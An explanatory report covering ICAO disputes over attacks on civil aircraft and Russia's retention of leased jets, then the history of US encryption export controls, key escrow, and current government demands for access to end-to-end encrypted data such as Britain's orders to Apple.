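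ICAO's members adopted an amendment, Article 3 bis, in May 1984. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering lives when they intercept one. A state may order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying without permission or if the state has reasonable grounds to think someone is misusing it. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence.

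The amendment took more than 14 years to come into force, and as a treaty it binds only the states that ratified it. By June 2003, 125 of the convention's 188 parties had done so. The amendment's wording still suggests a wider duty, because the parties "recognize" that every state must refrain from firing on civil aircraft.

On 23 May 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers falsely told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board and recommended landing in Minsk. Belarus also sent up a fighter jet but did not fire on the plane. Searchers found no bomb after the plane landed, but police arrested the opposition journalist Roman Protasevich and his girlfriend, Sofia Sapega.

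ICAO investigators concluded that the threat was deliberately false. They got crucial evidence from the Minsk controller who had handled the flight and had since left Belarus. In July 2022 ICAO's Council condemned the Belarusian government for unlawful interference with the flight. The practical penalties came from governments. By then the EU had already closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines, and American prosecutors had charged four Belarusian officials with conspiring to commit air piracy.

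### What ICAO could decide about Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reports that a Russian-made Buk missile hit the aircraft over an area where pro-Russian separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder. Russia denies responsibility and blames Ukraine.

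Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council in March 2022, under the convention's procedure for disputes between states. Russia stopped taking part in 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis. According to ICAO, the Council had never before ruled on the merits of such a dispute.

The Council's written decision followed on 30 June. It ordered the three governments to immediately begin good-faith negotiations on "full reparation", according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council 17 July 2025* (2025). The European Court of Human Rights separately held Russia responsible on 9 July.

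Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 18 September 2025. Under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal suspends this kind of decision until the Court rules, so Russia has no duty to negotiate for now.

Russia's main argument rests on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. If that clause suspends the whole convention during a conflict, the Council had no power to hear the case. The Council took a narrower view. In a passage quoted in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026), it accepted that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the laws of armed conflict. On that reading, an attack on an airliner during a war can still violate Article 3 bis if it breaks those laws.

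Pezzano argues that a state that starts an illegal war should not be able to use it to escape its treaty duties. He concedes that this principle would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has ruled that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Council's reading gives Australia and the Netherlands a better argument, since it does not depend on who started the war.

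Russia also disputes the evidence and the Council's fitness to judge it. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, as reported in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. She is right, and this is a weakness when the Council must decide disputed facts. The convention partly guards against it by barring the parties to a dispute from voting on it and by allowing an appeal to a court.

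The ban on voting by parties to a dispute can leave the Council unable to reach a decision. *Moscow’s Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* examines a separate case that Russia brought against 37 states over the sanctions and airspace closures that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A decision needs a majority of all 36 Council members, or 19 votes. If 18 members are parties to a dispute, the remaining 18 cannot decide it even if they all agree.

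Russia filed its written case at the ICJ on 29 June 2026. In November it was still promising to expose the investigators' bias, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The judges have few precedents. In *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, Foysal counts five proceedings over Council decisions, three of which the Court had decided.

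Such a dispute can also end in a settlement. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice the following year. The two governments settled and dropped the case in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

Iran is now on the other side of a similar case. Its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took the matter to ICAO. Iran has appealed against the Council's decision to hear it. According to the ICJ (2025), Iran also complains that the Council held one vote on two separate objections.

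Even if Australia and the Netherlands win, ICAO cannot collect compensation, though its Assembly can suspend the voting rights of a state that defies a final ruling. The convention's strongest penalty, closing other countries' airspace to an offender, applies to airlines that disobey, so it does not cover the missile attack. An ICJ judgment would bind Russia, but the UN Security Council would have to enforce it, and Russia has a veto there.

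ICAO has also tried to keep airliners away from fighting. When MH17 was hit, Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and the aircraft was 1,000 feet above that. The convention allows a state to close its airspace but does not clearly require it to. In 2025, ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution calling on governments to assess the danger and on airlines to make their own checks. In a 2026 statement, ICAO still described a growing risk of civil aircraft being targeted or caught in crossfire.

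### Russia keeps the leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing about 515 jets from foreign companies. The aviation data firm Cirium valued them at roughly $10 billion. Many of the jets were on Bermuda's register, which made Bermuda responsible for their airworthiness certificates. The EU banned aircraft leasing to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing contracts.

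Bermuda suspended the certificates on 12 March because its officials could no longer be sure that the aircraft were safe. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines put the foreign aircraft on Russia's register and obtain Russian certificates. The owners had not agreed, and many of the aircraft were still on their old registers. Under Article 18 of the convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. The rule is meant to make clear which government must supervise an aircraft.

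ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Russia, and its Council reported Russia's breaches to the Assembly. Russia lost its seat on the Council in October 2022 and failed to win it back in 2025. In April 2022, the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its blacklist and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating.

These measures had some effect on flights abroad. Foreign courts could seize disputed aircraft when they landed, so Russian airlines kept many of them at home. Even China, which had not joined the sanctions, reportedly refused entry to aircraft unless Russian airlines could show that they had been removed from their foreign registers.

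Flights inside Russia could continue because they need no other country's permission. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021. They obtained Western parts through intermediaries in other countries and took some from grounded aircraft. A smaller country, more dependent on international routes, would have found it much harder to keep its airlines running.

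The owners got some of their money back but did not recover most of the aircraft. Starting in 2023, Russian airlines bought many of the jets through settlements that the Russian state financed. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled that insurers had to compensate lessors for other jets, including about $1 billion for AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor.

Russia has not left ICAO and still wants benefits from the system. In 2025 it asked ICAO's members to ease restrictions on aircraft parts, arguing that the restrictions endangered passengers. The argument has some merit, because an airline that cannot buy approved parts is harder to keep safe, whoever is to blame for the shortage. Outsiders also struggle to measure the damage to safety, because the foreign regulators and manufacturers who used to follow these aircraft closely no longer have normal access to them.

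## What was the encryption fight of the 1990s about, and why did the controls fall?

Russia could keep the airliners it had leased but could not copy them, whereas anyone can copy an encryption program in seconds and send it abroad. The US government still tried to control encryption in the 1990s, through two policies that people often confuse. Export controls limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell to foreigners, mainly to protect American spying on foreign communications. Key escrow, which left spare decryption keys with a third party, was mainly meant to help the police at home.

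### What a key-length limit does

An encryption key is a long number. The procedure for scrambling a message can be public, because nobody can read the message without the key. But an eavesdropper can try every possible key. Key length is measured in bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, unveiled a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long such a machine would take to try every key. On average it would find the right one in half that time.

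| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Even without a special machine, 40-bit keys gave little protection. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress requested. A few months later, an MIT student did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

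These figures apply to systems that use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Two people using such a system first have to share the key secretly, for example by courier. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how to avoid this in a paper that van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* calls a landmark. In public-key cryptography, each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key will unscramble it. This lets a web browser send a card number safely to a shop it has never dealt with.

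Public keys have to be much longer than the keys for ordinary ciphers. An attacker can break RSA, the best-known public-key system, by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large public number, which is much faster than trying every key. Researchers first did this for a 512-bit RSA number in August 1999, so a 512-bit RSA key was weak even though a 128-bit key was strong for an ordinary cipher.

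### The first disputes were about research

Until the 1970s, the most advanced American work on encryption took place largely within the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. That changed when banks and other businesses began to need encryption and university researchers began to study it.

In 1975 the government proposed a cipher developed at IBM as a national standard. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but the Data Encryption Standard (DES), issued in 1977, had a key of only 56 bits. The NSA had recommended changes, and critics suspected the agency of weakening the cipher so that it could read encrypted messages. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. The shorter key weakened DES, but the National Research Council notes that some of the NSA's other suggestions seem to have strengthened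 it against a form of attack that few outsiders knew about.

The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. An NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that a conference talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. The agency imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted it. In 1980 it offered to take over the National Science Foundation's funding of unclassified encryption research, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the field.

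The two sides settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes. Vermeer considers this an early success because academics accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in their work. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the effort a "dramatic failure" because the government had wanted legal power over research and did not get it. In their view, officials then realised that they could still control which products people used.

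### Encryption as a munition

The US government controlled encryption exports mainly through the US Munitions List. Exporting anything on the list required a licence from the State Department, which relied heavily on the NSA's advice about encryption. A licence normally named the foreign customer and could take months to get. Officials could refuse it on broad grounds of national interest, and the exporter could not challenge the decision in court.

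Goods on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items were much easier to export. The government reviewed a product once, and the company could then sell it widely. Software companies wanted their products moved to that list, and in 1992 they reached a deal that allowed this for mass-market software if it used one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a key of no more than 40 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the company a key and some test data, and compared the encrypted result with the correct answer.

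The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The government allowed banks much stronger encryption because it wanted to protect the financial system.

Even encryption limited to 40-bit keys could hamper the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select the messages worth recording, which it cannot do if they are scrambled. The agency can record every encrypted message and break them later if there are only a few, but a large number can overwhelm its storage even if the encryption is weak. This is one reason officials wanted to slow the spread of encryption as well as limit its strength.

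Zimmermann's program PGP used keys far longer than the rules allowed, and copies spread abroad over the internet soon after he released it. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the publication. Diffie and Landau suggest the book may explain why the investigation ended. Prosecutors would have had trouble explaining why source code that was legal in a printed book counted as a munition on a disk.

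American controls also depended on other countries having similar ones. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export rules through a committee called COCOM. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, had more members, including Russia, but each government made its own licensing decisions. In December 1998 the members agreed to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, other encryption of up to 56 bits, and 512-bit key management products, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

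The agreement tightened some controls. Wassenaar's rules had exempted mass-market software, and the members removed encryption from that exemption. Members could previously let companies freely export a mass-market program with a 128-bit key, but such a program now became subject to control.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with the DES cipher. Officials feared that a mass market for such phones would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit keys allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit keys of DES.

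Each chip had its own permanent key. The manufacturer would split that key into two parts and give one to each of two government agencies, so that neither agency could use the key alone. When two people made a call, their phones set up a temporary key to encrypt it. The chip also transmitted a copy of the temporary key, locked with its permanent key, along with a serial number that investigators could read. Police with a court order would use the serial number to request both parts of the permanent key, then combine them to unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

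The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it received opposed the plan. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a design flaw that let users keep the encryption while bypassing the escrow.

AT&T put the chip in its phone, but few people bought the phone. Independent experts could not examine a classified cipher, and software companies could not use one that existed only in hardware. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. Criminals could avoid the chip because other kinds of encryption remained legal. Escrow did better when the government was the customer. In 1995 the Pentagon specified 750,000 encryption cards from a related programme for its messaging system.

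The administration then offered companies an incentive, proposing in 1995 to relax export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved third party held copies of the keys. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a broader term for systems that let someone other than the user obtain the key.

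### The case for access, and two replies

The government's case was stronger than its opponents often admitted. Court orders had long allowed police to open mail and tap telephones, and unbreakable encryption would let suspects defeat those orders. Intelligence agencies also needed to read the messages of hostile governments and terrorists. Escrow seemed to offer a compromise, since law-abiding people would get strong protection and could recover their files if they lost the key. Officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, but they wanted to delay it. Licence applications also showed them what companies were developing.

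The National Research Council's committee agreed that encryption would seriously impair some investigations, but judged that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Encryption prevents crime, by protecting trade secrets and bank transfers, for example, and helps national security by protecting power grids and telephone networks. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without seeing classified material.

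It therefore recommended loosening export controls without abolishing them, so that companies could easily export 56-bit DES and could sell stronger products to approved foreign firms that agreed to provide decrypted information when lawfully requested. The committee opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and suggested that Congress consider making it a crime to use encryption to commit another crime.

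The committee wanted the government to try escrow on its own communications first. Nobody had run escrow on a large scale, and there was no evidence that it would solve the most serious problems facing the police. The committee thought new technical tools for investigators would probably achieve more than pushing escrow on customers who did not want it.

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists made a more technical objection. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined what any system of government access would require. Someone has to store the keys, or another means of obtaining them, and that store becomes a valuable target for thieves and foreign spies. Staff can also misuse it or take bribes. Many secure systems destroy the temporary key after each conversation so that someone who breaks in later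 cannot read old messages, but key recovery requires a way to get that key back.

Abelson and colleagues also questioned the claim that businesses needed key recovery anyway. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee dies or leaves, but it rarely needs one for a telephone call, because if the call fails it can make another. But the police wanted access to calls, quickly and without the user's knowledge. A national system would have to handle requests from thousands of police agencies, and checking each request securely would be difficult and expensive.

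This left open whether escrow could work on a small scale. In the 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, the group said supporters of key recovery had to show that the benefits outweighed the "substantial risks and costs". The government had a reasonable answer to part of the argument, since splitting keys between agencies does make abuse harder. But it had not tested a system anywhere near the size it was proposing.

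### Three lawsuits over source code

Three Americans challenged the export controls under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. All three cases concerned source code, and the courts disagreed about whether it is speech or a working part of a machine.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department said the book could be exported freely but classified the disk as a munition. In March 1996 a federal court in Washington ruled for the government, finding that the rules were aimed at what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. Karn appealed, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question because the Commerce Department had taken over the export controls.

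Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his victory by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. At the government's request, the court agreed on 30 September to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the ruling, so it no longer counted as precedent. The export rules changed before the rehearing could take place.

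Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. His lawsuit failed in 1998, when a district judge held that source code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the controls in place and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new rules. It noted that national security might still justify some restrictions.

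### Did the controls slow the use of encryption?

The export controls probably did limit the use of encryption, both abroad and in the United States. The National Research Council found that they had "a nontrivial impact" on its use worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign competitors offered popular programs with good encryption built in. Someone abroad could download a separate program such as PGP, but most people use whatever comes with their software.

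Americans could legally use encryption of any strength. But companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions of their products, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the administration used export controls to influence what was available at home. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in North America with keys of up to 128 bits, but the downloadable version had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the downloadable version because it was much easier to get.

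In *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post on his cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein says that 95 per cent of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA. Some of that weak encryption caused security problems long after the rules changed.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also rare inside American companies that could legally have bought strong products, and the National Research Council attributed this partly to a lack of interest in security. Encryption was expensive to add and of little use until other people had it too.

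The controls worked less well against the targets that mattered most to the NSA. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and a determined user could find strong software online. Smaller governments and companies were more likely to rely on commercial products, so the NSA may still have gained a good deal from the delay. How much it learned as a result is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh that gain against the harm to everyone else's security.

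### Why the government gave way

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would allow exports of encryption of any key length to most customers. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.

By then the administration's preferred alternative had failed. It had offered companies easier exports in return for escrow, but few customers wanted products with escrow. In September 1998 it stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to promise key recovery. It also let companies sell stronger products to banks, insurers, health-care firms and online merchants in many countries. The 1998 machine had meanwhile shown that a small organisation could break 56-bit encryption, so further delay would have left other customers with unsafe products.

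Allied governments had not adopted escrow either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, did not endorse it in its March 1997 guidelines, despite American lobbying. In 1998 the Wassenaar members gave no special treatment to products with escrow. France, which had some of the strictest encryption laws in Europe, announced in January 1999 that it would allow 128-bit keys. American companies could therefore expect European rivals to sell products that they themselves could not.

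The evidence of foreign competition was weak when the debate began. Critics of the controls often cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But the company had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. The National Research Council found security weaknesses in many of the foreign products just by reading those brochures. One British product, for example, accepted single-character passwords.

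By 2000, competition was a more convincing threat. In *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged companies' fears that the European Union would free exports among its members and to some other countries, and promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. In October, after the EU had acted, the final version relaxed the rules again for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

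Electronic commerce increased the political pressure against the controls, mainly because it gave a large industry a reason to lobby. Online shops could still grow without strong encryption. According to the cr.yp.to blog, Amazon's revenue rose from less than $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while most encrypted web traffic still used weak keys. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, so the administration risked losing the decision to Congress.

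Vermeer also credits the First Amendment cases with making the controls harder to enforce. The timing gives this some support, because the White House made its announcement four months after Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit and two weeks before the court withdrew the ruling. The January rules also freed most publicly available source code, which is what the three plaintiffs had wanted to share. But even a final victory for Bernstein might not have freed finished commercial products, since the ruling covered only source code.

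Foreign competition and the failure of key escrow therefore explain the wider loosening of the controls better than the lawsuits do. The controls had been effective because American companies dominated the market, and officials risked damaging that dominance by keeping them after allies had dropped theirs.

### The controls that survived

The government kept some export controls on encryption when it relaxed the rules in January 2000. A company could sell a product with any key length to private customers abroad, but it usually had to submit the product for a technical review first. If officials did not object, the company could start selling 30 days after filing a complete application. Some exporters also had to report their sales afterwards.

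Exporters still needed a licence to sell many products to foreign governments, but not to sell them widely available retail software. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online without a review, as long as they told the Bureau of Export Administration where it was or sent a copy. The embargoes on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place. Encryption still has its own section on the American list of dual-use goods, and exporters need a licence for some specialised products.

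## Did the encryption dispute end in 2000?

The fight over exports largely ended in 2000, but the dispute over police access continued. That dispute mattered less for some years because phone companies and email providers could still read most of what their customers sent. An email might be encrypted between a laptop and the provider, but the provider decrypted it on arrival, so police with a warrant could get it from the provider.

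End-to-end encryption removed that option, because only the users' own devices hold the keys. WhatsApp finished introducing it in April 2016, for more than a billion users. Governments now rarely try to limit the strength of encryption. Instead, they ask for exceptional access, meaning any built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent.

### What a company can still hand over

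When someone installs an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, the phone creates a public and a private key and sends the public one to a directory on the company's server. When the user writes to a friend, the phone looks up the friend's public key and uses it to set up a temporary key that only the two phones have. The server passes on the scrambled message, and the friend's phone unscrambles it. The phones then delete the temporary key to protect old messages.

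A company that receives a warrant can therefore hand over scrambled text, and perhaps records of who contacted whom, but not readable messages. Police have to look for the readable messages on one of the phones or in a backup.

Backups matter a lot in practice. Apple's iCloud has an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores, including backups. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* lists the main categories of data affected.

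| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys normally | Who holds the keys with ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Device backups, photos, notes, files | Apple | The user's devices |
| Saved passwords, health data | The user's devices | The user's devices |
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |

Apple's iMessage conversations are always end-to-end encrypted in transit. But without Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an iCloud backup can contain the key to stored messages, so Apple can decrypt them if a court orders it to.

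### The case for access

Police argue, as they did in the 1990s, that a private company should not be able to put evidence beyond a judge's reach. James Comey, then FBI director, said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret back door. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says its orders to companies preserve existing powers to investigate terrorism and serious crime as technology changes, according to the trade publication Computer Weekly.

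Police figures on the size of the problem have been unreliable. In January 2018 the FBI said that in the previous year it had failed to open 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search. In May it admitted that it had counted many devices more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Child protection is a stronger argument because a company that scans its users' pictures can find new suspects, while a wiretap requires an existing one. Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati* puts reports of online child sexual abuse at 1 million in 2010 and more than 23 million in 2025, with the 2025 reports containing 61.8 million files. Reports of adults grooming children online rose more than thirtyfold in five years.

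These are numbers of reports, not of crimes or victims. Several companies may report the same picture, and more scanning produces more reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Still, many investigations begin with such a report, and a company cannot report a message it cannot read.

### The case against, and the best official reply

In July 2015, fifteen computer scientists, many of whom had studied key escrow in 1997, answered Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They accepted that police may carry out lawful surveillance, but identified three technical problems with building in police access.

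As in 1997, they warned that somebody would have to store keys that secure systems delete, and that thieves and spies would try to steal them. Security engineers normally protect such valuable keys by splitting them or keeping them offline, but police wanted access too quickly for either method. The extra code would also make systems more complex, and every new feature can interact with others to create a flaw. Flaws would be harder to find because outsiders could not easily test a function that police use covertly.

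Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be an even greater obstacle. If Britain can demand access from an American company, China can too, and the company has no technical way to limit access to governments that respect the law.

"Keys Under Doormats" also cites a 1992 forecast by an FBI unit that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible. That did not happen, and police gained far more data from the internet than they lost to encryption. The failed forecast is a reason to doubt later warnings, but few people used end-to-end encryption in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence about what happens when billions do.

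In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gave the most specific official reply. They suggested that a messaging company could secretly add a police officer to a suspect's conversation. The suspect's phone would then encrypt each message for the officer as well as the intended recipient. Nobody would have to store a master key or weaken the cipher, and police would need a separate intervention for each target.

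This avoids the dangerous store of keys, but the app would have to hide the extra participant from its user. In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that people could no longer trust the app to tell them who was in a conversation. The proposal also doesn't deal with jurisdiction, because any government could ask to join in the same way. In March 2025 the French National Assembly rejected a clause in a drug-trafficking bill that would have opened the way to this method.

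### Three tests of the warnings

Encryption programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. A year later, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced next.

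In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and dropped it the following year.

By then an intruder had exploited the design. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in its firewalls with a point of its own. In 2012 someone tampered with Juniper's software and replaced that point with another, which would let whoever knew the matching secret decrypt customers' private network traffic. The intruder did not need to steal the NSA's secret, because replacing the point was enough. Juniper announced the discovery only in December 2015. This is good evidence that an opening made for one party can be used by another, although a secret weakness in a little-examined product is not a fair test of an access system that experts have reviewed in public.

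The export rules of the 1990s also did damage long after they had gone. Many websites still supported the old 512-bit keys alongside modern ones. In March 2015 researchers described an attack, called FREAK, that took advantage of this:

1. A browser asks a website for a strong connection.
2. An attacker between the two changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit key, and a flaw in the browser makes it accept the key.
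4. The attacker breaks the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read the traffic.

Websites often reused the same weak key, so breaking it once could expose many connections. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public site, were initially open to the attack. In May researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, which affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains. Software makers repaired their products, and there is no public evidence of criminals using either attack on a large scale. But the weak encryption was still available 15 years after the policy behind it ended, because few people had removed the old code.

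The Salt Typhoon hacks are the test case that people most often misdescribe. In 2024 American investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telecommunications companies. By that December the White House had counted nine. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about American court-ordered surveillance requests, from which China could learn whom the FBI was watching.

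In August 2025 American and allied agencies said the hackers had mainly exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Many critics of exceptional access say the hackers got in through the systems that let American phone companies carry out wiretaps, a capability required by a 1994 law, but officials have not established this. The affair shows that surveillance data attracts spies, but not that the wiretap law gave them access to the networks.

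A clearer case came earlier, in 2004 and 2005, when intruders secretly switched on interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. After Salt Typhoon, CISA officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption the company has applied. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice.

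Apple received such a notice in January 2025. A later court document described duties covering iCloud users worldwide, but this was part of a set of assumed facts that allowed judges to hear arguments in public. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that the order did not permit bulk surveillance. Police would need a warrant for particular targets, although one warrant could cover several people in the same investigation.

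Apple did not build the capability. In February 2025 it stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain, and it challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Withdrawing ADP gave the British authorities much of what they wanted at home, because Apple still holds the keys to most British customers' backups, but it did nothing to meet the demand for data from users abroad.

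American politicians objected to that demand. President Trump compared it to something one hears about China. In August 2025 his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Apple and the Home Office agreed to end the first case, and the tribunal dismissed it on 6 October, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The dispute supports the warning about jurisdiction, because the US government would not accept an ally having access to Americans' data, even though its own FBI had asked for access.

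Apple brought a second case in July 2026. On 19 November three judges rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice would harm national security. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) write in their judgment that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but not Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that British officials had also briefed newspapers, with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or advisers.

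The contents of the notice remain secret. Apple's challenge rests on five grounds, and the tribunal can hear two of them entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Until then, Britons who had not already switched on ADP cannot get it.

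### The European Union's scanning rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. An app could do this without breaking the encryption by checking pictures on the phone before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. Software reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images.

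The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, says matching known images is effective and protects privacy. Critics reply that whoever controls the list of images decides what the phone searches for, and that the same software could search for political material. Apple announced its own version in August 2021 and abandoned it the following year after security researchers objected. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, said it would leave the EU rather than weaken its encryption.

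Finding new images, or adults grooming children, is harder because the software has to judge content it has never seen. If a service carried a billion messages a day and its software wrongly flagged one innocent message in 10,000, staff would face about 100,000 false alarms daily.

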